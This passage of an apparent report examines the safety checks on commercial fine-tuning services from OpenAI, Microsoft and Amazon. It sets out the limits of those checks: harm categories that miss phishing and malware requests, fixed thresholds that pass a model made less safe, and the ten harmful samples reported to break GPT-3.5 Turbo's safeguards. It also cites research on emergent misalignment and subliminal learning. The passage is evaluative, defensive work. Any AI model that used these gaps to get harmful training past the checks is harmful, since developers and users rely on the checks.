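Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a general testing tool in which one GPT-4o model attacks the application and another labels the results. The fine-tuning test may work in a similar way. If it does, GPT-4o would be testing and judging tuned versions of itself, and it might share some of their blind spots.

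The four harm types leave large gaps. Requests for malware or a phishing email don't clearly belong to any of them, although DataShield's main benchmark uses requests of this kind. A model that had become much more willing to write phishing emails could therefore pass.

OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a broader test, which OpenAI runs on the model after training. It covers 13 categories, including illicit advice, propaganda, threats and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and if too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which one. The guide doesn't describe a scan of the uploaded file, but customers have reported rejections for an "unsafe training file", so OpenAI evidently scans the files for at least some jobs.

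OpenAI's guide barely covers the other two checks. OpenAI asks for specific, clear questions and answers and a representative dataset, but doesn't suggest a diversity score or a minimum length. It recommends starting with 50 well-made samples and comparing the tuned model with the original. If the 50 samples make no difference, it advises rethinking the task before adding more. The smallest file it accepts has 10 samples, the same number of openly harmful samples that Qi and colleagues used to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

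Amazon's published policy focuses more on how people use a model than on its training data. AWS's *abuse detection* covers Bedrock, the company's service for running and customising models. It states that automated classifiers may check the use of models, including fine-tuned ones, for violations and recurring behaviour. It also makes customers responsible for keeping illegal images out of their uploads, and Amazon may scan for child sexual abuse material. Monitoring can catch a customer who deliberately trained a harmful model, but only once the model is in use, which is too late to help a team decide whether to train on a dataset.

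### Which services are still available

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

- On May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access.
- On July 2, access ended for those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026. Cloud and colleagues used that model for their owl experiments, and Gisler and colleagues used it for the paraphrases. Other researchers soon won't be able to repeat either experiment on the original model, which makes it harder to settle whether subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

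Microsoft still offered fine-tuning in May 2026, when its *fine tuning overview* recommended GPT-4.1 to beginners. Microsoft's safety page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 gets the same checks. Microsoft promised in an announcement about the older models to keep training available for GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026. Amazon also appears to still offer fine-tuning, since AWS's *Model customization access and security*, a guide for its European cloud, gave instructions for fine-tuning jobs in April 2026.

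### What a pass or a rejection tells the customer

Testing the tuned model is the more valuable of the two checks because it measures the effect of training, even when no harm is visible in the data. It could catch a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after training on lists and mathematics problems that no scan of the file would flag.

But a model can pass even if fine-tuning made it less safe, because the tests, as the two companies describe them, compare the tuned model with a fixed limit and not with the starting model. If the limit were 10% harmful answers, a model that went from 0% to 9% would pass. Neither page gives the actual limits, the number of test questions, or how often the test is wrong.

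Tests like these can also miss problems outside their categories. Neither company mentions asking the model the kind of open-ended question that exposed emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues trained their misaligned student models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so whatever checks applied to those jobs didn't stop the researchers from using the models. OpenAI may have changed its checks since, or made an exception for research.

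Rejections are hard to interpret too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a file for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The customer had run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict threshold, 0.001, and it flagged nothing. This is one person's account of a dataset that nobody else has seen. If it's accurate, OpenAI's file check differs from its public moderation model, so a team can't use that model to predict whether its data will pass.

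The safety test for a tuned model can also change. Another customer reports in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model trained on a dataset about planning data analysis failed, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was in the test. François and colleagues argue that open tools protect developers from unexpected updates of this kind, because developers control the whole system.

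These posts can't be used to estimate how common false rejections are, since people whose jobs go through normally have no reason to post. They also contain no information about harmful files that the services accepted. To measure how often that happens, someone would have to upload datasets with a known number of harmful samples, as Yang, Tao and colleagues did with moderation tools, and count how many the service let through.

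OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations of the tuned model. A team can test the model before and after fine-tuning with the same list of harmful requests, safe requests that sound dangerous, and open-ended questions. The team should keep the questions and answers on its own computers, because OpenAI plans to shut down its evaluation platform on November 30, 2026.
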